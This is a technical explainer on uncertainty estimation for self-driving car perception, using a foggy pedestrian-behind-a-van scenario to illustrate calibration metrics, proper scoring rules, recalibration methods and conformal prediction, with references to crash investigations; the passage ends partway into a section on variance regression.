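# Uncertainty estimation in autonomous-driving perception: perceptual uncertainty graphs and their limits

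## What a driving system perceives and how it can be wrong

Perception is the part of a self-driving car's software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings: where the road runs, what is on it, and how fast and in which direction each object is moving. The car plans its path around the objects in that description and has no direct way to avoid one that perception misses. Uncertainty estimation gives each item in the description a number, or a spread of possible values, that indicates how far to trust it. Some researchers link these estimates in graphs, for instance by connecting rain or occlusion to the probability of an error. The term "perceptual uncertainty graph" can refer to any of these graphs and has no settled definition.

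Suppose a pedestrian is waiting to cross a foggy street behind the front corner of a delivery van parked at the kerb. The van hides the lower half of the pedestrian's body from an approaching car. The head, shoulders and one arm are visible, but they barely stand out against the grey background.

### From sensor data to a planned path

In a camera image, fog lowers the contrast between the pedestrian's coat and the background. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light that returns after *t* seconds has travelled to a surface and back, so the surface is at a distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. For a shoulder 20 metres away, *t* is about 133 nanoseconds. Many thousands of these measurements make up a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. Fog droplets scatter the pulses, so fewer come back from the pedestrian and some come back from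 the fog. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog much better, and it also measures relative speed, but its outlines are coarse. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, that combining sensors usually gives better and more robust results but costs more and requires more computation.

Neural networks turn these data into perception outputs. A detection network draws a box around the pedestrian and gives it a class and a score. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so the visible shoulders become a patch of "pedestrian" beside a block of "van". A bird's-eye-view map shows the scene from above. The software places the evidence on the ground plane, using distances from the lidar or ones a network infers from the images, and estimates how likely each grid cell is to be occupied. Boxes are compact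 and keep each object's identity, as Wang and colleagues explain, but they rely on a fixed list of classes and fit irregular objects badly. Grids can represent irregular shapes, but they don't show which cells belong to the same person, and they use a lot of computation on empty road.

Tracking then links the boxes from successive frames into one history per object. Prediction takes the observations *o* from the last few seconds and produces a probability distribution over future states *s*. Wang and colleagues write this as *p*(*s*) = *f*(*o*), where *f* is the prediction model. For the pedestrian, likely futures include staying at the kerb and stepping out. Planning chooses a path and a speed based on these futures, and control turns that choice into steering and braking.

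Information is lost between these stages. If the detection network gives the pedestrian's box a score of 0.35 and the software discards everything below 0.5, the prediction stage receives an empty stretch of road, just as it would if the network had found no trace of a person. Wang and colleagues count such thresholds among the bottlenecks of the conventional design, along with the steps that delete overlapping boxes and assign each box to a single track.

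Newer designs have less distinct boundaries between components. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system from the robotaxi operator Waymo in which one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. The network passes on explicit objects and embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers that preserve more detail. Waymo keeps the objects partly because they allow safety checks while the car is driving. Other researchers train a single network to go from sensor data straight to a driving decision. Such a network doesn't have to output the boxes that object-level uncertainty estimates describe.

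### Four kinds of error

Perception can go wrong even when every component is working properly. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* points out that software can cause serious hazards even if it meets its specification and runs on fault-free hardware. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, by Gansch and Adee, attributes such performance limitations to uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge.

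A false alarm is a detection that corresponds to no real object, such as a "pedestrian" detected in thick fog. The car may brake for nothing, which puts the traffic behind it at some risk. In a classification error, the box is in the right place but has the wrong label, such as "cyclist" or "road sign", so the system predicts the wrong kind of movement. An error in position or size can matter just as much, since half a metre can separate a person on the pavement from a person in the lane. A missed object is a real object that the system fails to detect.

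The boundaries between these errors depend partly on convention. Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with those drawn by human labellers, usually by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that exactly fits the visible upper half of the pedestrian scores 0.5 against a label for the whole body. If the benchmark's threshold is 0.5, the box counts as a correct detection, but at a slightly higher threshold it counts as two errors, a false alarm and a missed object.

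An error at one stage of perception can also cause errors at later stages. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classed her variously as a car, a bicycle and "other", and restarted her track each time the class changed, so it never built up the history that would have shown her moving into the car's path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the software identified a bicycle on a collision course 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. However, the NTSB named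 the safety operator's failure to watch the road, not the perception error, as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating nine crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency has raised a concern but has not yet concluded that a defect exists.

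### Scores, noise and ignorance

Most detection networks give each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training raises the score for boxes that match a label and lowers it for the rest, so the score resembles a probability. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 70 of every 100 pedestrian boxes with a score of 0.7 contain a real pedestrian. Training does not guarantee calibration, so it must be checked separately.

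A single score also combines several kinds of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues separate uncertainty about whether an object is present, what class it belongs to, and where its box lies. At the van, a network might give a high probability that something is there, split its class probabilities between pedestrian and cyclist, and be uncertain about the distance by a metre. Some networks output a separate likelihood of presence, while others add "background" to the list of classes. According to the survey, most prediction models use neither and take only a yes or no on whether an object is present.

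Researchers also divide uncertainty by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the sensor data, and more training data would not remove it. Even a perfect model, which has the exact distribution *p*(*y* | *x*) of the true scene state *y* given the sensor data *x*, would often leave several states possible, because the same few grey pixels and lidar points fit a person who faces the road and a person who faces away. A real network only approximates *p*(*y* | *x*) from a finite set of examples, and epistemic uncertainty is the doubt about that approximation. If the training set held ten thousand pedestrians in sunshine and a dozen in fog, the epistemic uncertainty at the van would be large, and more foggy examples could reduce it.

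A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 resembles the scene with the van. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, and a Waymo car hit the child, who had minor injuries. According to Waymo's statement, quoted in School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*, the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA has opened an investigation. If Waymo's account is accurate, the problem was that the SUV blocked the car's view. More training images could not have shown the system where this child was a second earlier, although they could teach it that children are likely to appear near a school.

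The line between aleatoric and epistemic moves with the equipment. Let *H* stand for entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. On average, an extra sensor cannot increase the uncertainty that remains for a perfect model:

*H*(*y* | camera, radar) ≤ *H*(*y* | camera).

Part of the uncertainty that is irreducible for a car with only cameras therefore becomes reducible once the car has radar. What is reducible also depends on the model. A network that processes one frame at a time has no information about a pedestrian fully hidden behind the van, but one that uses earlier frames may retain some information about a person who walked behind it two seconds ago. Wang and colleagues describe several detectors that use past observations to handle long occlusions. "Aleatoric" thus means irreducible for a given set of sensors and a given kind of model.

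### When conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training or calibration and those of use. In symbols, the joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) is no longer the one from which the training examples came. Machine-learning researchers sort the cases by which part of the distribution has moved:

- In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. The car meets fog after training in clear weather, but a given image would still deserve the same label.
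- In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes while each kind of object looks as it did before. Outside a school, more of the people behind parked vans are children.
- In concept shift, *p*(*y* | *x*) itself changes. If a knock tilts the camera, the same pixels now correspond to a different spot on the road.
- A new class may also appear. A delivery robot waits behind the van, and the network's list of classes has no entry for it.

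Real changes mix these types. Fog alters the images and probably also the number of people out walking. Engineers specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the automation may operate. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* breaks this domain down into time of day, road type, geographic area, traffic and weather. Specifying the domain does not ensure that the training data cover it, so fog can be a permitted condition and still be almost absent from the data.

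### Perceptual uncertainty as a measure of performance

In their position paper *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) group these sources of doubt under the term "perceptual uncertainty". They build on the international guide to measurement uncertainty, in which accuracy is a qualitative notion because nobody can know the true value of a measured quantity. Engineers following the guide instead estimate the range of values they could reasonably attribute to the quantity. Czarnecki and Salay extend this approach to all of perception. They use "perceptual uncertainty" to mean the limited knowledge of the true state of the world that perception yields, which can be expressed as a probability distribution over the possible states.

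This makes it something that a safety requirement can limit. Engineers work out which facts the car must establish in which situations and how much crash risk a wrong answer would bring. They then set a detection range, a time limit and a bound on the uncertainty. For the van scene the requirement would cover the pedestrian's position, pose and movement at a stated level of occlusion and light. Accuracy on a test set is one piece of evidence that the system meets the bound, and a weak one if the test set contains no fog. Czarnecki and Salay therefore identify seven factors that influence the uncertainty:

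| Factor | In the scene with the van | Means of assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual uncertainty | Does a person waiting at the kerb count as a pedestrian? | Expert review, disagreement among labellers |
| Coverage of development situations | Few foggy streets with parked vans in the data | Coverage and frequency counts, data collection in the field |
| Situation uncertainty | Van and fog hide the body | Distance, occlusion, illumination, clutter |
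| Sensor properties | Camera resolution, lidar range, sensor placement | Sensitivity studies |
| Labelling uncertainty | One labeller boxes the whole body, another the visible half | Established measures of labeller disagreement |
| Model uncertainty | Unclear what the network has learned about half-visible people | Confidence measures at run time |
| Operational domain uncertainty | Fog thicker than any in training, or a misaligned camera | Novelty detection |

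An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its training data, can detect novel inputs because it tends to reconstruct them poorly. The factors also affect one another. A vague concept makes labellers disagree, and gaps in coverage raise model uncertainty, which raises perceptual uncertainty. (Czarnecki and Salay write that the gaps reduce perceptual uncertainty, evidently by mistake.) Situation and sensor factors are mostly aleatoric, while coverage, model and operational domain are mostly epistemic. Concept and labelling fit neither category well, because more data labelled under the same vague instructions would reproduce the same disagreement. Czarnecki and Salay map the causes of uncertainty but measure none of the effects, which they leave for later work to analyse systematically.

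In their account, uncertainty can also belong to either the perception algorithm or the engineers. The algorithm may compute a distribution over states while the car drives, for example a probability of 0.6 that a pedestrian is about to step out. Or it may output only a best guess, such as "standing still", and engineers then judge from test results how often such guesses are wrong. The run-time estimate applies to one pedestrian at one moment, and a planner can slow the car in response. The engineers' estimate applies to a whole class of situations and informs the decision whether the car should drive in fog at all. The two estimates can differ. A network may output a probability of 0.95 in fog so dense that its developers, who never tested it there, would put little trust in the figure.

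NHTSA has asked Tesla both what its FSD system can recognise while driving and what its engineers already know about its limits. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of July 2026, the agency asks how FSD identifies reduced visibility while driving, giving confidence scores and sensor-status monitoring as examples, and how long it takes to alert the driver. It also asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which engineers would know from tests. Finally, it asks which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. In those conditions the car cannot give a run-time warning, so any caution has to come from what its engineers already know.

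## Calibration, ranking and coverage: three meanings of a good estimate

What makes an uncertainty estimate good depends on its use. Suppose the detection network gives the pedestrian beside the van a score of 0.7. If the planner uses that score to weigh the drawbacks of braking against the risk of a collision, 0.7 has to be the actual probability that the detection is correct. If the software only uses scores to choose which boxes to check against the radar, wrong boxes just need lower scores than right ones. To keep a safe distance, the planner needs a range of positions that almost always includes the pedestrian's true position. Researchers call these properties calibration, ranking ability and coverage, and an estimate that has one of them may lack the others.

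### Calibration and ranking

In symbols, calibration requires that for every value *p*

*P*(right | score = *p*) = *p*.

No test set contains enough boxes with a score of exactly 0.7314 to check this directly, so researchers sort outputs into bins by score and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|,

where *B*ₘ is the set of outputs in bin *m*, *N* is the number of outputs, acc is the share that is right and conf is the mean score. Suppose 200 of 1,000 boxes have scores between 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.75, and 130 of them contain a pedestrian. The gap is 0.10, and the bin adds 0.02 to the ECE. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of outputs, as Kängsepp and Kull (2022), in *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View*, explain. They also use reliability diagrams,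 which plot the share of right outputs against the mean score in each bin. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal.

Suppose two detectors each produce boxes that are right 90% of the time. The constant detector gives every box a score of 0.9, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help separate right boxes from wrong ones. The two-score detector gives 0.99 to each right box and 0.6 to each wrong one. A cut-off anywhere between those values would remove all its errors, but the scores are miscalibrated because boxes at 0.99 are always right and boxes at 0.6 are always wrong. With the two scores in separate bins, its ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069. Wide bins can understate miscalibration. With a single bin for all boxes, the ECE would be only 0.051, because underconfidence at 0.99 would partly cancel overconfidence at 0.6.

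The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The two-score detector has an AUROC of 1, and the constant detector has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

A risk-coverage curve is closer to how a car might use a ranking. It plots the error rate among the highest-scoring boxes against the fraction of boxes kept. ("Coverage" here means that fraction, which is unrelated to the coverage of sets and intervals.) The constant detector has an error rate of 10% at every fraction, while the two-score detector's error rate stays at zero until 90% of the boxes are kept, then climbs to 10% as the rest are added. A smaller area under the curve means that the errors are lower in the ranking.

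Real detectors can also rank about equally well and differ widely in calibration. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, gave each image an uncertainty equal to the average of 1 − *p* over its three most confident boxes. They tested how well this separated images with familiar kinds of object from images with none. Two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and ATSS, had AUROCs of 94.1% and 94.2%, but their calibration errors, on a version of ECE for detectors, were 43.3% and 15.7%. The comparison is loose, because the AUROC is computed over whole images and the calibration error over boxes, so a high AUROC here doesn't show that a detector can pick out its own wrong boxes. The AUROC also depends heavily on how the boxes are combined. When Oksuz and colleagues summed the uncertainties of all boxes,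 Faster R-CNN's AUROC fell to 20.9%, far worse than chance. They suspect that the many noisy, low-confidence boxes in each image caused the drop.

### One number for both

A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. If no other probability does as well, the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

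*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures miscalibration and is zero only when *p* = *q*. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is small when the detector can separate cases that are nearly certain to be right from those nearly certain to be wrong. The log score, −ln of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, is also strictly proper but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A false alarm with a score of 0.99 receives a penalty of 4.6, while the Brier penalty for a single output never exceeds 1.

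| Measure | Constant detector | Two-score detector | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.069 | lower |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | higher |
| Area under risk-coverage curve | 0.100 | 0.005 | lower |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.036 | lower |
| Log score | 0.325 | 0.101 | lower |

The two-score detector does better under both scoring rules, although it is the miscalibrated one. A better Brier score therefore doesn't imply better calibration, and the two properties have to be reported separately to show which one improved.

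Many networks train on the log score under the name of cross-entropy loss, which might suggest that calibrated scores come for free. In detectors, small changes to the loss can spoil this. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, analyse detectors of the DETR family, which output several hundred predictions per image. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with one prediction and treats the rest as background. Because background is so common, the loss gives it a lower weight *w*, for instance 0.1. If a prediction has probability *P* of being the one paired with an object, its loss is lowest when its score for "some object" is

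*P* / (*P* + *w*(1 − *P*)).

With *w* = 1, this equals *P*. With *w* = 0.1 and *P* = 0.5, it is 0.91. Park and colleagues found that *P* is usually close to 0 or 1, where the distortion is small, so the distortion should matter most in ambiguous scenes, such as when two pedestrians partly overlap.

### Temperature scaling and its relatives

Engineers can often improve calibration after training by adjusting the scores with a function fitted on held-out data. Temperature scaling, the best-known method, has a single parameter *T*. It converts the score to a logit, divides by *T* and converts back:

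*z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),  *p*′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)).

With several classes, engineers divide every class's logit by *T* in the same way before the network turns the logits into probabilities. They choose the *T* that gives the lowest log score on the held-out data. An overconfident network needs *T* above 1. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and a score of 0.5 does not change.

For a single score, temperature scaling never changes the order of the outputs, so it doesn't change the AUROC and could not help the constant detector. It also can't calibrate the two-score detector. Every box at 0.6 is wrong, so that score should drop to 0, but no temperature can move a score from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling adds a shift, replacing *z*/*T* with *az* + *b*. A large *a* and a suitably negative *b* would move 0.99 towards 1 and 0.6 towards 0.

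Isotonic regression is more flexible still. It can fit any function that never decreases, so it can raise scores in one range and lower them in another. It also needs more data, especially for rare events. When Kängsepp and Kull used it on the cells of a bird's-eye-view map, they set the lowest permitted probability to one divided by the number of validation examples. With ten thousand examples, the minimum is one in ten thousand, because that is too little data to justify estimating the chance of a pedestrian in some cell at one in a million.

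### What counts as a right box

Accuracy is easy to count for an image classifier, which gives one answer per image, but a detector can output any number of boxes for any number of objects. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers and colleagues (2020) therefore use the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which replaces accuracy in the ECE formula with precision, the share of boxes that match a real object. Their bins can also depend on a box's position and size. For a detector they tested on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, miscalibration depended strongly on the box's position, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that it is generally worse at the edges of the image than in the middle. This matters for driving because people who step into the road often enter the image from the side. However, finer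 binning requires more detections to fill the bins, and the fullest version used by Küppers and colleagues, with five bins for each of five properties, has 3,125 of them.

Whether a box matches depends on the overlap threshold, as with the half-hidden pedestrian by the van, so the same score can be too low under one threshold and too high under another. The KITTI driving benchmark requires an overlap of 0.7 for cars, while nuScenes ignores overlap and uses the distance between box centres, as the lidar study *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out. That study uses an overlap of 0.5 for both datasets. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) follows the nuScenes rule and accepts a box if its centre lies within two metres of the real one. Because the matching rules differ, D-ECE values from these papers can't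 be compared directly.

Averaging over several thresholds doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Classification* (2023) estimates calibration error at a range of thresholds and object sizes, and shows that two detectors with the same accuracy on medium-sized objects can differ in calibration. But Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, object to averaging the errors into one figure. If a box has an overlap of 0.6 and a score of *p*, its score should be 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0 at a threshold of 0.7. The two errors, 1 − *p* and *p*, add up to 1 whatever *p* is, so no score gives a lower average error than any other.

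Overlap is an unreliable measure of match for very small objects. If a box 40 pixels wide is off by two pixels sideways, the overlap is still 0.90, but for a box four pixels wide the same error reduces it to 0.33. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) finds this problem in infrared drone images of people and proposes a different measure. It treats overlap as stable for cameras on vehicles. That seems fair for nearby objects, but a distant pedestrian can also be only a few pixels wide in a car's camera image.

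The score can instead describe the fit of the box as well as its class. The localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) of Oksuz and colleagues compares the mean score in each bin with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. If 90% of the boxes in a bin are correct and those boxes have an average overlap of 0.8, the bin's mean score should be 0.72. Kuzucu and colleagues drop the threshold in their version, LaECE₀. A box's score should then equal its expected overlap with the real object, and a box that touches no object counts as zero overlap.

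These definitions conflict. Kuzucu and colleagues tested D-DETR, a detector trained on COCO, which started with a D-ECE of 12.8% and a LaECE of 13.2%. Platt scaling fitted to precision cut the D-ECE to 0.9% but raised the LaECE to 16.3%. Platt scaling fitted to precision times overlap lowered the LaECE to 11.5% but only reduced the D-ECE to 11.0%. A claim that a detector is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure. A planner that needs the probability that somebody is there should have scores fitted to precision, because scores that also reflect how well the box fits would understate that probability for a half-hidden pedestrian.

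### Cut-offs and crowds of faint boxes

Researchers usually measure calibration only on boxes that score above a cut-off, most often 0.3. Kuzucu and colleagues found that the choice of cut-off can change which method ranks best. Cal-DETR, a detector whose training includes a calibration term, did better than temperature scaling at 0.3 but worse at every other cut-off they tried. Another detector, RS R-CNN, had the worst D-ECE of five at 0.3 and the best at 0.7. Researchers normally compute average precision, the common accuracy measure, on the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image. A paper that follows both conventions therefore reports calibration for one set of boxes and accuracy for another, and a deployed car may use neither set.

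Without a score cut-off, low-scoring boxes dominate the average. Oksuz and colleagues note that ATSS outputs an average of 86.4 boxes per COCO image, though the images contain only 7.3 objects on average. They added dummy one-pixel boxes with a score of 0, which are perfectly calibrated because they are never right. As the number of dummies increased, average precision stayed exactly the same and the calibration error fell. For example, ten boxes with a gap of 0.2 have an ECE of 0.2, and adding 90 dummies lowers it to 0.02. An alternative measure gives each bin equal weight, so the dummies can't dilute the other bins, but then a bin with three boxes counts as much as one with three thousand.

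Duplicates cause a similar problem. Suppose a detector draws two good boxes around one pedestrian, each with a score of 0.9. The usual matching rule counts the second box as a false alarm, so precision is 50% and the scores look far too high. *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (2026) counts both boxes as right, because it evaluates whether a box can locate a person, not which box is matched to that person. Most detectors delete duplicates before output, which also changes calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that post-processing turned Faster R-CNN's underconfident object scores into overconfident ones.

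Park and colleagues found that detectors of the DETR family tend to give one prediction per object a meaningful score and push the others close to zero, even when their boxes fit well. A box with a score of 0.05 may therefore be a doubtful object or a duplicate of a clear one, and nothing in the output distinguishes the two. They conclude that engineers should assess the network and its filter together. They also note that a filter can score well on measures like D-ECE by discarding nearly every box. Their object-level calibration error instead averages a Brier score over real objects and gives a penalty of 1 to any object that no remaining box overlaps, so it counts missed objects, which D-ECE leaves out. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports an ECE of at most 0.03 for YOLO detectors in all the weather it tested. A detector with an ECE that low could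 still miss many pedestrians, because ECE averages over the boxes a detector outputs.

Kuzucu and colleagues propose to measure calibration and accuracy on the same boxes, namely those the car would use. They set the cut-off by minimising the localisation-recall-precision error on held-out data:

LRP = (*N*_FP + *N*_FN + Σ *E*_loc) / (*N*_FP + *N*_FN + *N*_TP).

The *N* terms count false alarms (FP), missed objects (FN) and correct boxes (TP), and *E*_loc, which ranges from 0 to 1, increases as the correct boxes fit worse. A low cut-off adds false alarms and a high one adds missed objects, so the best value lies in between. At this cut-off and after recalibration, Co-DETR, a strong detector, found 77.3% of the objects in COCO images, so more than a fifth of the objects had no score. It was found that 89.9% of its boxes were correct, with an average overlap of 81.2%, and the scores differed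 from the overlaps by an average of 19.3 percentage points. Together, these figures are much more informative than a calibration error alone.

### Which repairs work

Many papers on detector calibration propose new training methods and compare them with temperature scaling. Kuzucu and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair because earlier work fitted the recalibration function on a different dataset from the one used for testing. Their reruns support this. For D-DETR on COCO, isotonic regression fitted on a different dataset gave a D-ECE of 14.2%, worse than the 12.8% without recalibration. When fitted on held-out COCO images, it gave 1.3%, compared with 8.7% for Cal-DETR, one of the training methods.

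The baseline detectors also had problems. Researchers had trained D-DETR on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, for the same number of passes as others use on the much larger COCO, which left it undertrained. Its D-ECE was then 13.8%, and Cal-DETR's was 8.4%. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both for longer and on larger images, the figures fell to 2.9% and 4.0%. This made D-DETR slightly better calibrated and slightly more accurate than Cal-DETR, which was designed for calibration.

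The shift term in Platt scaling also matters in practice. On Cityscapes, adding it to per-class temperature scaling reduced LaECE₀ from 12.7% to 9.6%. Across 14 detectors on COCO, isotonic regression narrowed the range of LaECE₀ from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9%. This suggests that raw calibration is a rather poor basis for choosing between detectors, since an easy adjustment removes most of the differences. *Correctness Metric Matters* concludes that training methods are worthwhile only if they improve something that rescaling cannot recover. Ranking ability is an obvious candidate.

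A detector can be well calibrated on average and still have large errors on individual boxes. On Cityscapes, isotonic regression cut D-DETR's LaECE₀ from 20.3% to 9.0%, but the mean gap between each box's score and its overlap with the ground truth fell only from 26.0 to 23.7 points. LaECE₀ averages within bins, so scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. This offsetting doesn't help a planner, which decides about one pedestrian at a time.

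### Coverage and split conformal prediction

Perception software can output a set of answers, such as {pedestrian, cyclist}, or an interval, such as a distance between 19 and 21 metres, instead of a single answer with a score. The empirical coverage of these outputs is the share of test cases in which the set or interval contains the true value.

Some detectors output a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for each coordinate of a box. If errors follow a normal distribution, the interval *μ* ± 1.645*σ* should have 90% coverage, meaning that it contains the true value 90% of the time. If it does so only 75% of the time, the network's standard deviations are too small. Beemelmanns and colleagues compare stated and actual coverage at every level from 0 to 100% and measure the area between the two curves, using only boxes that match a real object.

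Split conformal prediction doesn't need the normal distribution. It works with any trained network and a set of labelled examples that the network has not seen. Suppose engineers have 999 held-out pedestrian boxes and want intervals for distance with 90% coverage:

1. For each box, calculate the error, the absolute difference between predicted and true distance.
2. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
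3. Take the error at position (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. Say it is 0.8 metres.
4. For every new pedestrian, output the predicted distance plus or minus 0.8 metres.

This works because, if the new pedestrian's box comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors. The interval contains the true distance if the new error is no larger than the 900th smallest old one, which happens for 900 of the 1,000 possible ranks. The probability is the same for a poor network, but the 900th error is larger. With *n* held-out boxes and a permitted error rate *α*, the interval uses the old error at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

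The 90% is an average over both possible sets of held-out boxes and new boxes. With 999 independent held-out boxes, the coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Boxes from driving data are rarely independent, though. If 999 boxes show 30 pedestrians in successive video frames, they contain much less information than 999 independent boxes would. The lidar study reports that frames from one recorded sequence in its own data are not independent, so an evaluation that counts every frame overstates the evidence. If the car meets conditions unlike those of the held-out boxes, the counting argument no longer applies.

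Coverage also doesn't measure usefulness. A system that outputs an interval containing every possible position for nine pedestrians in ten and an empty interval for the tenth has exactly 90% coverage. The interval of ±0.8 metres is more sensible, but it is the same for a person in full view and for one behind a van in fog, so it cannot rank the two by uncertainty. Coverage figures should therefore be reported with the size of the prediction sets. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) trains a function that adapts the error measure to the context. In object detection, including on the driving datasets BDD100K and Cityscapes, this cut interval width by about half, from 102 to 51 pixels in one comparison, while coverage stayed at 90%.

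### When the average hides a failure

Suppose 95% of a car's frames are clear and 5% are foggy, and the intervals contain the true value in 92% of clear frames and 52% of foggy ones. Average coverage is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90, which satisfies the procedure's guarantee because that guarantee applies only to the average. But the intervals miss the true value in 48% of foggy frames, six times the rate in clear ones. Foggy frames therefore account for 24% of the failures, although they make up only 5% of all frames.

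The gap between average and worst-class coverage can be even wider. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested conformal prediction on general image classifiers that had to recognise sketches. Average coverage was about 86%, but for the worst class it was close to zero.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, with one list of errors for clear frames and another for fog. This restores 90% coverage within each group if the car can identify which group it is in and the engineers have enough examples, which means at least nine per group. With only eight foggy boxes, the formula would need to use the ninth-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only safe interval is infinite. With nine, the interval is as wide as the largest error among them. The number of groups also grows quickly, because each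 combination of conditions, such as fog at night near a school, would need its own list.

Instead of using fixed groups, other methods give more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new one, so that a difficult scene gets its interval from other difficult scenes. This weighting can break the exact coverage guarantee, so *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) splits the held-out data in two. It uses one part to learn how large errors tend to be in different kinds of scene, and the other to calculate separate corrections for scenes labelled safe and unsafe, so that the many safe scenes can't hide failures on the unsafe ones.

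*Context-Aware Conformal Prediction for VLM-Based Driving Scene QA* (2026) uses the car's planner to measure difficulty. It tests vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images in words, on 16,655 question-and-answer pairs from *WaymoQA* (2025), a dataset about safety-critical driving scenes seen through several cameras. For each question, conformal prediction outputs a small set of candidate answers. The new method, CA-CP, adds the planner's uncertainty and the stability of its planned path over time to the calibration. In the version that worked best, the system finds the held-out questions closest to the new one, weights them by closeness and sets the size of the answer set from their errors.

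The study measures success by worst-slab coverage, which is the lowest coverage in any band of questions above a minimum size when the questions are ordered by the VLM's own uncertainty. CA-CP raised worst-slab coverage for all six VLMs tested. It also raised average coverage in the worst-covered groups, and the best version needed only modestly larger answer sets. The improvement in all six models is reasonable evidence that a planner's behaviour contains information about difficulty that the VLM's own features lack.

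However, measuring coverage within bands of VLM uncertainty can miss low coverage in other groups of questions. If a model is as confident in fog as in sunshine, foggy questions are spread across all the bands, and their coverage could stay low without showing up in any of them. The planner's signals can also miss perception errors. If perception has missed the pedestrian behind the van, the planner plans for an empty street and may well produce a stable path with high confidence.

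## How perception networks are made to report uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show how far a box might be from the pedestrian beside the van, or whether the network is uncertain because of noisy data or gaps in its training. To find out, engineers have to train the network differently, run several versions of it, or compare its internal features with those of the training data.

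### Predicting a variance

Variance regression adds one output for each coordinate. Besides its best estimate *μ*, the network predicts a variance *σ*², and training treats the labelled value *y* as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The probability density of *y* is then

exp(−(*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²)) / √(2π*σ*²).

Its negative logarithm, without the constant, is the loss:

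*L* = (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ½ ln *σ*².

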